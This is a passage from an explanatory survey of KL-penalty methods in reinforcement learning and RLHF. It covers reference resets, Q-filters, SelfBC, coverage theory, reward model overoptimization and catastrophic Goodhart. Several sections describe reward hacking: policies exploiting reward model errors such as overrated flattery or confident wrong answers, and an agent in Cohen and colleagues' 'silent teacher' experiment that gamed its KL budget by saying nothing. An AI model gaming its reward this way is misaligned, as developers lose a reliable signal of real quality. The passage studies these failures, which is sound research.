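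Ackermann and colleagues derive this equivalence and then show that actual training departs from it. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts with a learned reward model. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, both to label the comparisons that trained the learned one and to score the final summaries. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, and another used β = 0.06 with a fixed reference. The two should match after five rounds. Their scores from the learned reward model were roughly equal, but the run with resets scored significantly higher with the gold model.

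| Model | Win rate with a fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The win rates measure how often the gold model preferred a model's summary to the reference summary. For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed coefficient that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the resets. They also tested a schedule that kept the original reference model and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, so that each round had the same ideal optimum as with resets. This schedule did better than a constant coefficient but worse than the resets.

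The theory assumes that training reaches the optimum in each round and doesn't describe the path there. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to that path. Late in each round, after the reward has stopped rising, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a region where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. They found that the learned reward model agreed better with the gold model in this region. The reset then keeps the next round near it, which a smaller coefficient with the old reference does not do. This fits their finding that longer rounds generally worked better, though they took more compute.

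The advantage was not consistent across tasks. On general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results, resets scored 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 percent at three model sizes, compared with 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 percent for an ordinary KL penalty. Penalizing the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, scored highest at all three sizes, with 18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 percent. These results are better evidence for the explanation than for resets as a general method.

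In 2026, whether researchers keep the KL penalty depends on the source of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work with checkable answers has generally removed it, citing the reports on the GLM-4.5 and OLMo models, though they also cite the Kimi team, which kept it for stability. With reward models trained on human preferences, a penalty toward a fixed reference is still standard. Zhang's moving reference makes a separate reference model unnecessary.

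## What if the demonstrations or the supervised model are poor?

A KL penalty can reduce the policy's reward more when the reference policy is poor, because the best policy is then further from the reference. If the demonstrator is careless and often takes bad actions, the penalty pulls the policy toward those actions. If the demonstrator is unskilled and almost never takes the best action, the penalty can keep the policy from learning it.

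Suppose a good action earns 1 and a poor one earns 0, with a reverse-KL penalty at β = 0.5. If a careless demonstrator takes the good action 40 percent of the time, the optimal policy takes it 83 percent of the time. If an unskilled demonstrator takes it once in 1,000 attempts, the optimal policy takes it only 0.7 percent of the time. Lowering β to 0.2 raises these rates to 99 percent and 13 percent. Weakening the penalty therefore corrects most of the careless demonstrator's mistakes well before it makes the unskilled demonstrator's rare good action common. It also gives less protection against actions whose reward is overestimated, so many researchers have tried to improve the reference policy instead.

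### Choosing and weighting the data

The simplest way to improve the reference is to clone better behavior, as AlphaStar's developers did when they fine-tuned on games won by strong players. But filtering whole recordings can discard a lot of useful data. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), Nair, McGrew and colleagues collected 100 human demonstrations of a simulated robot arm sliding a puck to a target, and only seven succeeded. A filter based on success would discard the other 93, though most of them probably contain good movements.

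Weighting the demonstrations by quality keeps all the data. *Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* (2021) trains a Q-function on the dataset, divides each Q-value by the largest one, and clones each action with a weight equal to the exponential of the result. If all Q-values are positive, the best action gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst, so the weighting changes the reference only mildly. On a HalfCheetah dataset that mixed half-trained and expert play, weighting each action by the total reward of its recording worked better than weighting by Q-value. Total reward may separate two such different players more reliably than a learned Q-function.

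Weighting the data in a cloning loss is equivalent to changing the reference policy. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) show in *SelfBC* that a weighted squared distance to the recorded actions pulls the policy toward their weighted mean. If the data contain torques of −0.8 and +0.8 equally often, and +0.8 has three times the weight, the loss pulls the policy toward 0.4. That is closer to the better action than the unweighted mean of 0, but it is still a torque that does not appear in the data.

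A developer can also push the policy away from a bad reference. Asadulaev and colleagues added their measure of distance from random behavior to IQL's training objective, which improved its scores on simulated walking and running tasks, especially Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

### Imitating only where the critic prefers the demonstration

Nair, McGrew and colleagues trained their robot arm with DDPG, using a cloning loss on the demonstrations. An ordinary cloning loss would always pull the policy back toward the demonstrator, so they added a *Q-filter*:

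L_BC = Σ (π(s) − a)² · 1[Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))]

The last factor is 1 if the critic gives the demonstrated action a higher value than the policy's own action, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a demonstrated grip succeeds 60 percent of the time. While the policy's grip succeeds 40 percent of the time, the loss pulls it toward the demonstration. Once the policy's grip succeeds 70 percent of the time, the loss disappears in that state but can continue in others. The filter therefore removes the imitation term without a schedule.

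With the filter, and with a reward only for the complete tower, the arm learned to stack three blocks in 99 percent of attempts. The success rate was 1 percent with cloning alone, and the same with cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of this gain came from combining the two kinds of training. Without the filter, the arm still learned the task, but more slowly. On taller towers, where the agent also earned rewards for each block it placed, the filter had mixed effects. Nair and colleagues suggest that these extra rewards made the agent less dependent on the demonstrations, so flaws in them mattered less. They ran only one or two random seeds on the taller towers, so small differences are hard to interpret.

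The Q-filter depends on an accurate critic. If the policy's grip succeeds 40 percent of the time but the critic estimates 70 percent, the filter turns imitation off just where it would help the policy. The critic is more likely to overrate the policy's actions than to underrate them, because training moves the policy toward actions that the critic overrates. An agent that practises will discover the mistake, but one trained on a fixed dataset won't, so the filter could remove the cloning term in exactly the states where it protects against extrapolation error.

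*Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) reports that using a Q-filter gave worse results in every test than gradually reducing the cloning loss. The paper suggests this may be because the critic's early errors weakened the guidance and the filter did not provide a smooth transition. *SCAPE* (2021) also warns that switching the loss on and off tends to make the gradients oscillate, which can keep the policy from converging.

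*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) makes the filter more tolerant. It keeps the cloning loss as long as

Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε · |Q(s, π(s))|

If ε is 0.1 and the policy's action has a Q-value of 50, the policy still imitates any demonstrated action with a value above 45. Small critic errors then no longer switch off imitation, but the policy also keeps imitating actions slightly worse than its own.

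Such a filter would have a further problem in DQfD, because the margin loss directly raises the Q-value of the human's action and would therefore distort the comparison the filter relies on. Nair and colleagues avoid most of this problem by applying the cloning loss only to the actor.

### Fitting the reference to successful behavior

*Keep Doing What Worked* (Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues, 2020) studies datasets from policies that pursued different goals. It argues that consistent but irrelevant behavior does more damage than random behavior, because a cloned policy can learn the consistent behavior and pull the new policy toward it.

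Siegel and colleagues train a reference policy, the advantage-weighted behavior model (ABM), alongside the main policy. The ABM clones a recorded action only if the return from that point on is at least as high as the critic's estimate for the current policy. They calculate this return by adding the rewards over a short stretch of the recording to the critic's value for the state where the stretch ends. The main policy then maximizes its Q-value within a fixed reverse-KL distance of the ABM. As the main policy improves, the ABM drops more of the data. AWAC uses a similar weighting to train the policy itself, while Siegel and colleagues use theirs to train the reference and let the main policy improve on it.

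On simulated robots, a plain cloned reference worked well except on Hopper. Some of the agents that produced the Hopper data had learned a poor way of jumping, so the recordings conflicted, and only ABM succeeded. In another test, a simulated arm had to learn seven tasks, from reaching for a block to stacking two, from one combined dataset. Lifting and stacking require different movements in similar situations, which made the plain reference too broad. Training with the ABM reference was faster and reached better scores, and the resulting policy did better than the ABM reference alone.

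The researchers also logged about two weeks of practice by a real robot arm on the same seven tasks. Using only this log, their method relearned all the tasks in under 12 hours and performed about as well as the original agent, which had needed more than 200 hours. They didn't run the plain reference on the real arm, so this result doesn't show how much filtering helped.

The door example from the AWAC section shows how such a filter can fail. Finger turns succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, palm presses in 40 percent and wrist hooks in 90 percent. The policy's overall success rate was 30 percent.

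| Movement | All attempts | Only successful attempts | Only movements better than the policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn with the fingers | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Press with the palm | 40% | 53% | 80% |
| Hook with the wrist | 10% | 30% | 20% |

A filter that selects recordings by their final outcome keeps finger turns that succeeded by luck, no matter how much the policy improves. A filter that uses the critic's estimate for each movement drops the finger turns immediately and the palm presses once the policy's success rate passes 40 percent. But if the critic wrongly estimated the policy's success rate at 95 percent, this filter would also reject the wrist hooks. The reference would then have no examples left for that state and would have to extrapolate from other states.

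### Letting the reference follow the learner

No filter can produce an action that is missing from the data. *SelfBC* starts from TD3+BC but replaces the recorded action in the cloning term with the action of a slowly moving copy of the policy:

maximize  E[λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − π_slow(s))²]

After each update, the copy's weights move a small fraction τ of the way toward the policy's weights. At τ = 0.0001, the copy takes about 6,900 updates to cover half the distance to a fixed policy.

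In the one-joint example from the TD3+BC section, the recorded torque was 0, the critic gave higher values to larger torques, and TD3+BC stopped at 0.25. With the same settings, SelfBC's policy would stay about 0.25 ahead of its reference while the reference kept moving toward it. At τ = 0.0001, the policy would reach the joint's limit of 1 after about 30,000 updates. SelfBC therefore avoids a permanent loss of performance from imitation if larger torques really are better, but its imitation term only delays the mistake if the critic is wrong.

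The experiments are consistent with this. Faster reference updates made the policy move away from the data sooner, and scores fell once it had moved too far. Very slow updates made learning slow. The table gives average D4RL scores for the simulated robots. The first column covers six datasets from half-trained policies and their training histories, and the second adds six that contain expert data.

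| Method | Without expert data | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 63.1 | 82.7 |
| ReBRAC | 79.4 | 92.9 |
| CPI-RE | 83.8 | 94.2 |
| SelfBC | 83.2 | 94.1 |
| SelfBC from the best starting policy | 86.8 | 97.3 |
| SelfBC with five references averaged | 87.4 | 96.4 |
| EDAC | 84.9 | 97.8 |

SelfBC improves on TD3+BC by a large margin, but its basic version only matches CPI-RE. CPI-RE also updates its reference, but it keeps a constraint based on the dataset. EDAC, which lowers uncertain value estimates instead of constraining the policy, has the highest overall average. The SelfBC version with the best starting policy depends on a choice the researchers made by hand, which would be difficult without a simulator. Averaging five references avoids that choice and reduces noise.

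SelfBC also needs a good starting point. It starts with a policy already trained by an ordinary constrained method and uses a copy of that policy as the first reference. When the researchers used a plain cloned policy as the first reference instead, performance fell more than in any other test. They explain that averaging two networks' weights works only if the networks are already similar. In another test, they replaced the reference only once, with the pretrained policy. This still beat the pretraining method on the datasets without expert play, so some of the gain comes from a single better reference.

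### When the reference did not produce the data

A penalty toward a reference policy limits extrapolation error only when the reference stays close to the behavior policy, even if the reference is excellent. Suppose every recording shows people pressing a door handle with the palm, while the reference comes from an expert who hooks it with the wrist. The penalty then pulls the policy toward wrist hooks, for which the critic has no data.

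Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) make this condition precise in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*. Under a reverse-KL penalty, the optimal policy gives some probability to every action the reference policy might take. If the reference policy also generated the data, it is the behavior policy, so the behavior policy gives those actions some probability too. Otherwise, the theory has to assume that the behavior policy covers the reference policy's actions in every state the optimal policy visits.

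Hao and colleagues prove that a simple form of Q-learning with the penalty can then come within ε of the best penalized objective using an amount of data that grows only in proportion to 1/ε. But their bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β and with the square of the number of steps. For ten steps and β = 1, this factor is about 6 · 10⁴⁷. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from the value estimates removes this factor. These are upper limits on the data required, so the simple method may do far better in practice. They still suggest that developers should account for uncertainty directly rather than rely on the reference for that.

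In RLHF, the reference policy can easily differ from the policy that produced the reward model's training data. The reference may be a new SFT model, while the reward model was trained on comparisons of responses from older or entirely different models. Staying close to the SFT model then keeps the language fluent, but it doesn't ensure that the reward model was trained on similar responses.

### Which model should be the reference in RLHF?

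The SFT model is still the usual choice, according to both *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

The *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, is the main alternative to the SFT model as a reference that needs no further training. Suppose the base model answers a question directly 2 percent of the time and otherwise continues with more questions, while the SFT model answers directly 90 percent of the time. A policy that always answers is at least 3.9 nats from the base model but can be only about 0.1 nats from the SFT model. With the base model as the reference, much of the penalty therefore discourages changes that every developer wants. However, the base model may give more probability to good answers unlike those in the SFT examples. If the examples are mediocre, SFT can make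 such answers rarer, and a penalty for moving away from the SFT model then helps keep them rare.

*SALSA* (2024) averages the weights of two SFT models that differ only in their random seeds and uses the result as the reference. An equal mix worked best. Averaging can reduce differences due to chance, but it can't correct a flaw in the training examples, which both models share.

Another option is to penalize the distance from several models at once, which *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies in theory. An equally weighted reverse KL penalty to two models has the same optimum as a penalty toward their geometric mean, while forward KL corresponds to their ordinary average. If one model gives a response a probability of 40 percent and the other 0.01 percent, the geometric mean is 0.6 percent (before rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1) and the ordinary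 average is 20 percent. With reverse KL, a very low probability from one model can therefore nearly rule out a response that is likely under the other. This is useful if the low probability reflects a real problem with the response, and harmful if it only reflects a gap in that model's training.

ProRL resets its reference to earlier checkpoints from reinforcement learning, which already give higher probability to behavior that the reward favored. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead uses a moving average of the policy's weights, much as SelfBC does, and compares it to the slowly updated target networks in deep Q-learning. Both kinds of reference have the weakness seen in the torque example. If the policy has begun to exploit an error in the reward model, the new reference includes that behavior, and the penalty no longer discourages it.

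No study yet seems to directly compare base, SFT, averaged and checkpoint references on the same task. The reset experiments of Ackermann and colleagues come closest. In those experiments, the newer reference helped with summaries but not consistently with general instructions.

### When the reference only predicts a trusted person

Even excellent demonstrations may not produce a safe reference model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference model trained to predict a person who can be trusted to avoid certain outcomes. They argue that limiting an agent's KL divergence from this imitator is a weaker constraint than applying the same limit to its divergence from the person, and that it can fail to constrain a capable agent.

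Part of the reason is that cloning reduces KL(person, imitator), the opposite direction from the penalty. This divergence hardly rises if the imitator gives a little probability to things the person never does. If the imitator gives 1 percent probability to an action the person never takes, KL(person, imitator) is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. An agent that always takes that action is only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

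More data hardly brings the imitator closer to the person in new situations, according to the paper's main theorem. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behavior and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. For any program that has predicted the person well so far, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximizing reward. Until the event occurs, no data can distinguish the two. If the switch adds 30 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻³⁰, or about a billionth, of the shorter one's weight.

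After the event, an agent can therefore follow a nearly reward-maximizing policy with a total KL divergence of about 21 nats (30 · log 2), however long it continues to act. The number of bits depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe. The amount of data matters only because, as it grows, the simplest events are no longer new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. If maximizing the reward is harmful, a fixed KL limit would have to be quite tight to prevent it.

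Rudner and colleagues found the reverse problem in robotics. Their cloned policy was far too certain in unfamiliar states, so it blocked useful actions. The idealized imitator is properly uncertain in those states, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that uncertainty.

### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, a pretrained language model, played the student and also served as the reference. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. A constant KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter or so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a hard limit into the agent, capping its total KL divergence from the reference at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

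With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its allowance in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it chose the untrained model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85 percent.

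The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, even though the same total limit allowed less divergence per token. Silence was about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with a limit of 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token. Their limits are of the same order as the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used, although Ziegler's targets applied to texts of only 24 tokens.

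The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push a predictive model into a simple pattern while incurring only a small KL penalty. But the theorem relies on behavior being simple because it maximizes reward, and silence was simple for a different reason. Mixtral is also not the idealized imitator, and the experiment had no trusted teacher for comparison. Cohen and colleagues think that real teachers are silent in this way in fewer than 1 in 22,000 conversations, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats, but they did not measure it.

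### An imitator that asks for help

If the reference were the person's own policy, a finite limit on the KL divergence would rule out everything the person never does, so Cohen and colleagues don't consider the KL divergence itself the problem. They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 98 and 2 percent and another gives them 100 and 0 percent, the imitator uses 98 and 0 percent. With the remaining 2 percent probability, the agent asks a person for help.

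If the set includes a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. The requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and the paper includes no experiments with it. A group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group could miss an important possibility.

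Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* raised the more basic objection that the approach stops working when people want a system to do something they could not do themselves. One commenter answered that past rewards can't always be extrapolated to new situations either, so imitation may not be the more limited of the two. The reply was that judgments of results may generalize further than examples of behavior, since a person can reward a system for winning at chess or curing malaria even if they would never take some of the steps themselves. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but they concede that any penalty against radically inhuman behavior could hold back a more capable system.

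## Do the lessons hold when the reward is itself learned?

How closely a developer should keep a policy to its reference depends on what could go wrong otherwise. In Atari and StarCraft, the main danger was that the agent's own estimates could be wrong, while in RLHF the learned reward may be wrong too.

### How the settings differ

| | Atari and StarCraft | Offline robot learning | RLHF | Problems with checkable answers |
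|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | The game | The simulator, as recorded in the data | A model of human comparisons | A rule or program |
| Main source of error | Too little exploration | Values of unrecorded actions | The reward model | Gaps in the rule |
| What new samples correct | The agent's value estimates | Nothing, since there are none | Estimates of the learned reward, but not a frozen reward model | Estimates of the checked reward |
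| Horizon | Hundreds or thousands of actions | Hundreds of actions | One response | One response or a series of steps |
| Starting policy | Weaker than the best players | Usually untrained | A fluent SFT model | A fluent model that may fail most hard problems |

When the imitation term fades in a game, the agent loses only guidance. If it then drifts from human play and gets worse, it loses matches and training reverses the change. A simulator's reward can also be wrong, as when the R2D3 agent exploited a faulty sensor, but such errors are rare enough for a designer to find and fix.

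In RLHF, the policy also learns from fresh samples. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that its advantage estimates are therefore accurate, unlike an offline agent's, but the reward is always somewhat wrong. If the reward model overrates flattery by 2 points, sampling 10,000 flattering responses gives the policy a precise estimate of their reward that is still 2 points too high. A developer who lets β fall to zero in RLHF loses both guidance and a limit on how much the policy exploits such errors.

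The imitation term's guidance is also less useful in RLHF, because an SFT model already writes complete answers, which gives reinforcement learning scores to compare from the first batch. AlphaStar's penalty preserved strategies that earned no reward until the agent had carried out a long series of actions well. RLHF programs also usually give the reward model's score at the end of the response, and spread the KL penalty over the tokens, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But the environment adds little difficulty, because it only appends each chosen token to the text. Hard mathematics problems are the exception, because even a fluent model may almost never earn a reward on them.

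### Is a wrong reward model like a wrong critic?

In a task with only one decision, a critic and a reward model are nearly the same thing. The critic's target has no next state, so it is just the recorded reward, and the critic learns to predict reward from data. A reward model does the same job when the whole response counts as one action, except that it learns from comparisons.

In the three-action example, the critic wrongly valued an action absent from the data at 5.0, and an unconstrained policy always chose it. A reward model that gave an untested response a score of 5.0 would produce the same policy, and every penalty would change that policy in the same way. Both kinds of network err more where they have little data, and maximization favors the errors that are too high. The offline argument for staying near the data therefore applies to RLHF too, provided the reward model's data resemble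 the reference policy's responses.

But a reward model's errors cannot compound the way a critic's can, because its training targets come from human comparisons and not from its own predictions. In the example of the robot that earns 1 for every upright step, overrating the next action by half a percent at each update raised the critic's estimate from 100 to 198. A reward model that overrated every upright step by half a percent would raise the total only to 100.5.

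A reward model can also be wrong about responses that are common in its data. An offline critic learns from recorded rewards, which are correct in a simulator, while a reward model learns from raters' choices. Some of Ziegler's labelers apparently treated copied sentences as a sign of accuracy, and the Atari annotators disliked seeing the character die even when the game had no penalty for it. More comparisons from the same people would only make the model reproduce such preferences more exactly.

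Suppose the SFT model gives a correct but cautious answer 80 percent of the time and a confident wrong one 20 percent of the time. If raters prefer the confident answer in 60 percent of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the wrong answer 94 percent of the time, although its KL divergence from the SFT model is only 1.3 nats. Both answers are common under the SFT model, so extrapolation does not cause the failure. A stronger penalty would reduce the damage, but it would equally reduce a real improvement with the same reward difference.

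A critic's errors shrink as the agent practices. The nearest equivalent in RLHF is to collect new comparisons. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes iterated versions that retrain the reward model on responses from the latest policy. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, continued comparisons kept agents from exploiting the reward model for long. New comparisons correct the reward model's mistakes about new behavior, but not a mistake that the raters keep making.

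### What happens when a policy optimizes a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can optimize a learned reward before the true reward falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the true reward. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90 percent of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

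They optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n:  d · (a − b · d)

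reinforcement learning:  d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks, then falls back to its starting value when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the factor is 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

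Better reward models postponed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, but four times as much data improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset, so that study gives no rule for how far a policy can safely move with a given number of comparisons.

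When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy earned a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score, so the extra proxy score had no real value. The higher proxy score is expected, because training with a reverse-KL penalty favors the policy with the highest proxy score at each distance from the reference. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would.

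Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO limits each update, which indirectly slows the growth of the total KL divergence, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained. The gold model labeled every comparison by its own scores, so the experiment contained no human bias. It measured errors that come from limited data and an imperfect network, which are the errors most like a critic's.

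Later studies confirm the rise and fall but reach different conclusions about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the trained models' GPT-4-judged win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. A correction for response length did not prevent the decline. A policy can therefore overoptimize a preference objective even if no reward model scores new responses during training.

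In contrast to the 2022 result, Ackermann and colleagues found that a KL penalty clearly helped in their experiments with general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge.

| Qwen 2.5 model | SFT model's win rate | After training without a penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

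Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping for all these runs, based on the win rate during training. If the penalty worked only as early stopping does, the runs without it should have done about as well, but they did 4 to 9 points worse. Some of the difference may come from tuning, since the researchers searched for the best penalty strength at each model size. The two studies also used different models and algorithms, so neither settles the question for RLHF in general.

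Even where the KL penalty helps, it doesn't correct the reward. It keeps the policy near the reference, but the policy is still optimized for a reward that may be wrong. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" and argues for improving the reward signal instead.

### When a few responses get enormous scores

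Gao and colleagues also considered the simplest kind of error, which is independent noise added to the true reward. If the noise and the true reward are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. This makes optimization inefficient, but it never lowers the true reward. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies' errors must have been of another kind.

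Kwa and colleagues show how much the largest errors matter. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. Suppose the reference policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t², and the high scores are all mistakes. A new policy produces responses scoring above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10 points. The table compares its KL divergence from the reference with the divergence in a light-tailed case, where the reference policy's scores exceed t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

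| t | Share of responses that exploit the error | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy gains its 10 points while its KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Because it hardly differs from the reference, its true quality hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Raising β doesn't help, because the formula for the best policy is π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, and a heavy tail makes Z infinite at every β. The objective therefore has no maximum.

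Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true quality are independent and both have light tails, quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, assuming it has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. If padding an answer raises its score and lowers its quality, for example, error and quality are linked, and the theorem no longer applies.

To see which case is more realistic, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one in 1 percent of its responses would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise its average reward by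 less than 0.03 points.

So these reward models don't seem open to the kind of exploitation in the heavy-tailed example, which incurs little KL penalty. But the researchers measured the models' scores rather than their errors, and rare texts that neither sampling nor the search found could still have extreme scores. Training might also never find a catastrophic policy that exists in theory. Capping the reward rules out the problem, since a response that appears once in 100,000 attempts can then add very little to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

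### What the theory of coverage guarantees

A reward model's accuracy on its own training data does not guarantee accuracy on the policy's responses. Tang and colleagues bound the difference between the learned and the true average reward of a policy by

√(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error on the reward model's data)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's prompts and responses from that data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the typical error on the data is 0.05. If the policy produces only responses that made up 1 percent of the data, in their original proportions, the first factor is 10 and the average reward could be wrong by 0.5. If the policy doesn't move at all, the factor is 1 and an error of 0.05 is still possible.

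The KL penalty is the same whether the reward is learned or true, so it cancels in the difference and does not appear in the bound. It can help only by keeping χ² small. It does not affect which prompts users send, so if they ask about subjects that the comparisons rarely covered, the error can grow even when the policy stays close to the reference.

Other recent theory asks how much fixed data a learner needs to find a good policy under a KL penalty. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, considers tasks with a finite list of states and actions, where each step earns between 0 and 1 and actions can have random outcomes. He proves that in some such tasks, no method can come within a small ε of the best penalized objective without a number of samples proportional to

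K · C · H³ / (ε · max(ε, β))

K is the number of state-action pairs and H is the effective number of steps. C measures how well the data cover the best penalized policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often that policy takes the action in that state to how often the pair appears in the data. If the policy uses a pair that is missing from the data, C is infinite. The earlier result by Hao and colleagues makes a similar coverage assumption, but their upper bound on the data needed grows with H⁷.

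Liu's method nearly reaches the lower limit if β is at least 1.4H. The penalty is then so strong that the best policy can make any action at most about twice as likely as the reference does. RLHF uses much weaker penalties. Liu also gives a guarantee for every β, with H⁴ in place of H³.

When the reference policy produced the data, the penalty guarantees some coverage. If a response's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the best policy is at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy to produce it. This limit is 2.7 at β = 1, but about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 490 million at β = 0.05. The argument works for text because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. It fails when outcomes are random. For that case, Liu proves a weaker guarantee, which allows paths that are rare under the best policy to be far rarer in the data.

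A weak penalty can also lead a learner to favor responses that succeeded by luck. Suppose the reference gives a common response 99 percent of the time, and it succeeds in half of all attempts. Another 1,000 responses share the remaining 1 percent equally and succeed 10 percent of the time. If the data contain one attempt at each of these rarer responses, about 100 of them will have succeeded every time they were tried. A learner that treats observed success rates as the true ones gives those lucky responses about 1 percent of its probability at β = 0.2 but 96 percent at β = 0.05, where its real success rate falls from 50 to about 12 percent. Liu proves that this simple approach can fail in a similar way, and that subtracting an allowance for uncertainty, as Hao and colleagues do, avoids the failure.

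Both Liu and Hao and colleagues bound the loss in the penalized objective, but a developer usually cares about reward alone. If a learned policy is within ε of the best penalized objective, its expected reward is within

ε + β · KL(π_best, π_ref)

of the highest possible, by the same argument that limited the asymptotic cost. To make the whole sum small, the developer has to reduce both ε and β. If the developer halves both, the data requirement of roughly 1/(εβ) grows fourfold. The advantage of needing data in proportion to only 1/ε therefore disappears when the goal is the best unpenalized reward.

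These theorems also assume that the recorded rewards are right on average. They cover the uncertainty from having few samples, but not a bias that all raters share. They don't give usable numbers for language models either, because K counts every possible text separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. A practical reward model has to generalize between texts, and the theorems don't cover that generalization.

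### Checked rewards can be incomplete

A program that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one gives a reward that is partly like a game score and partly like a reward model. The program applies the same rule to new responses as to old ones, and the reward can't exceed 1, so the heavy-tailed problem can't arise. But the check usually covers only part of what developers want.

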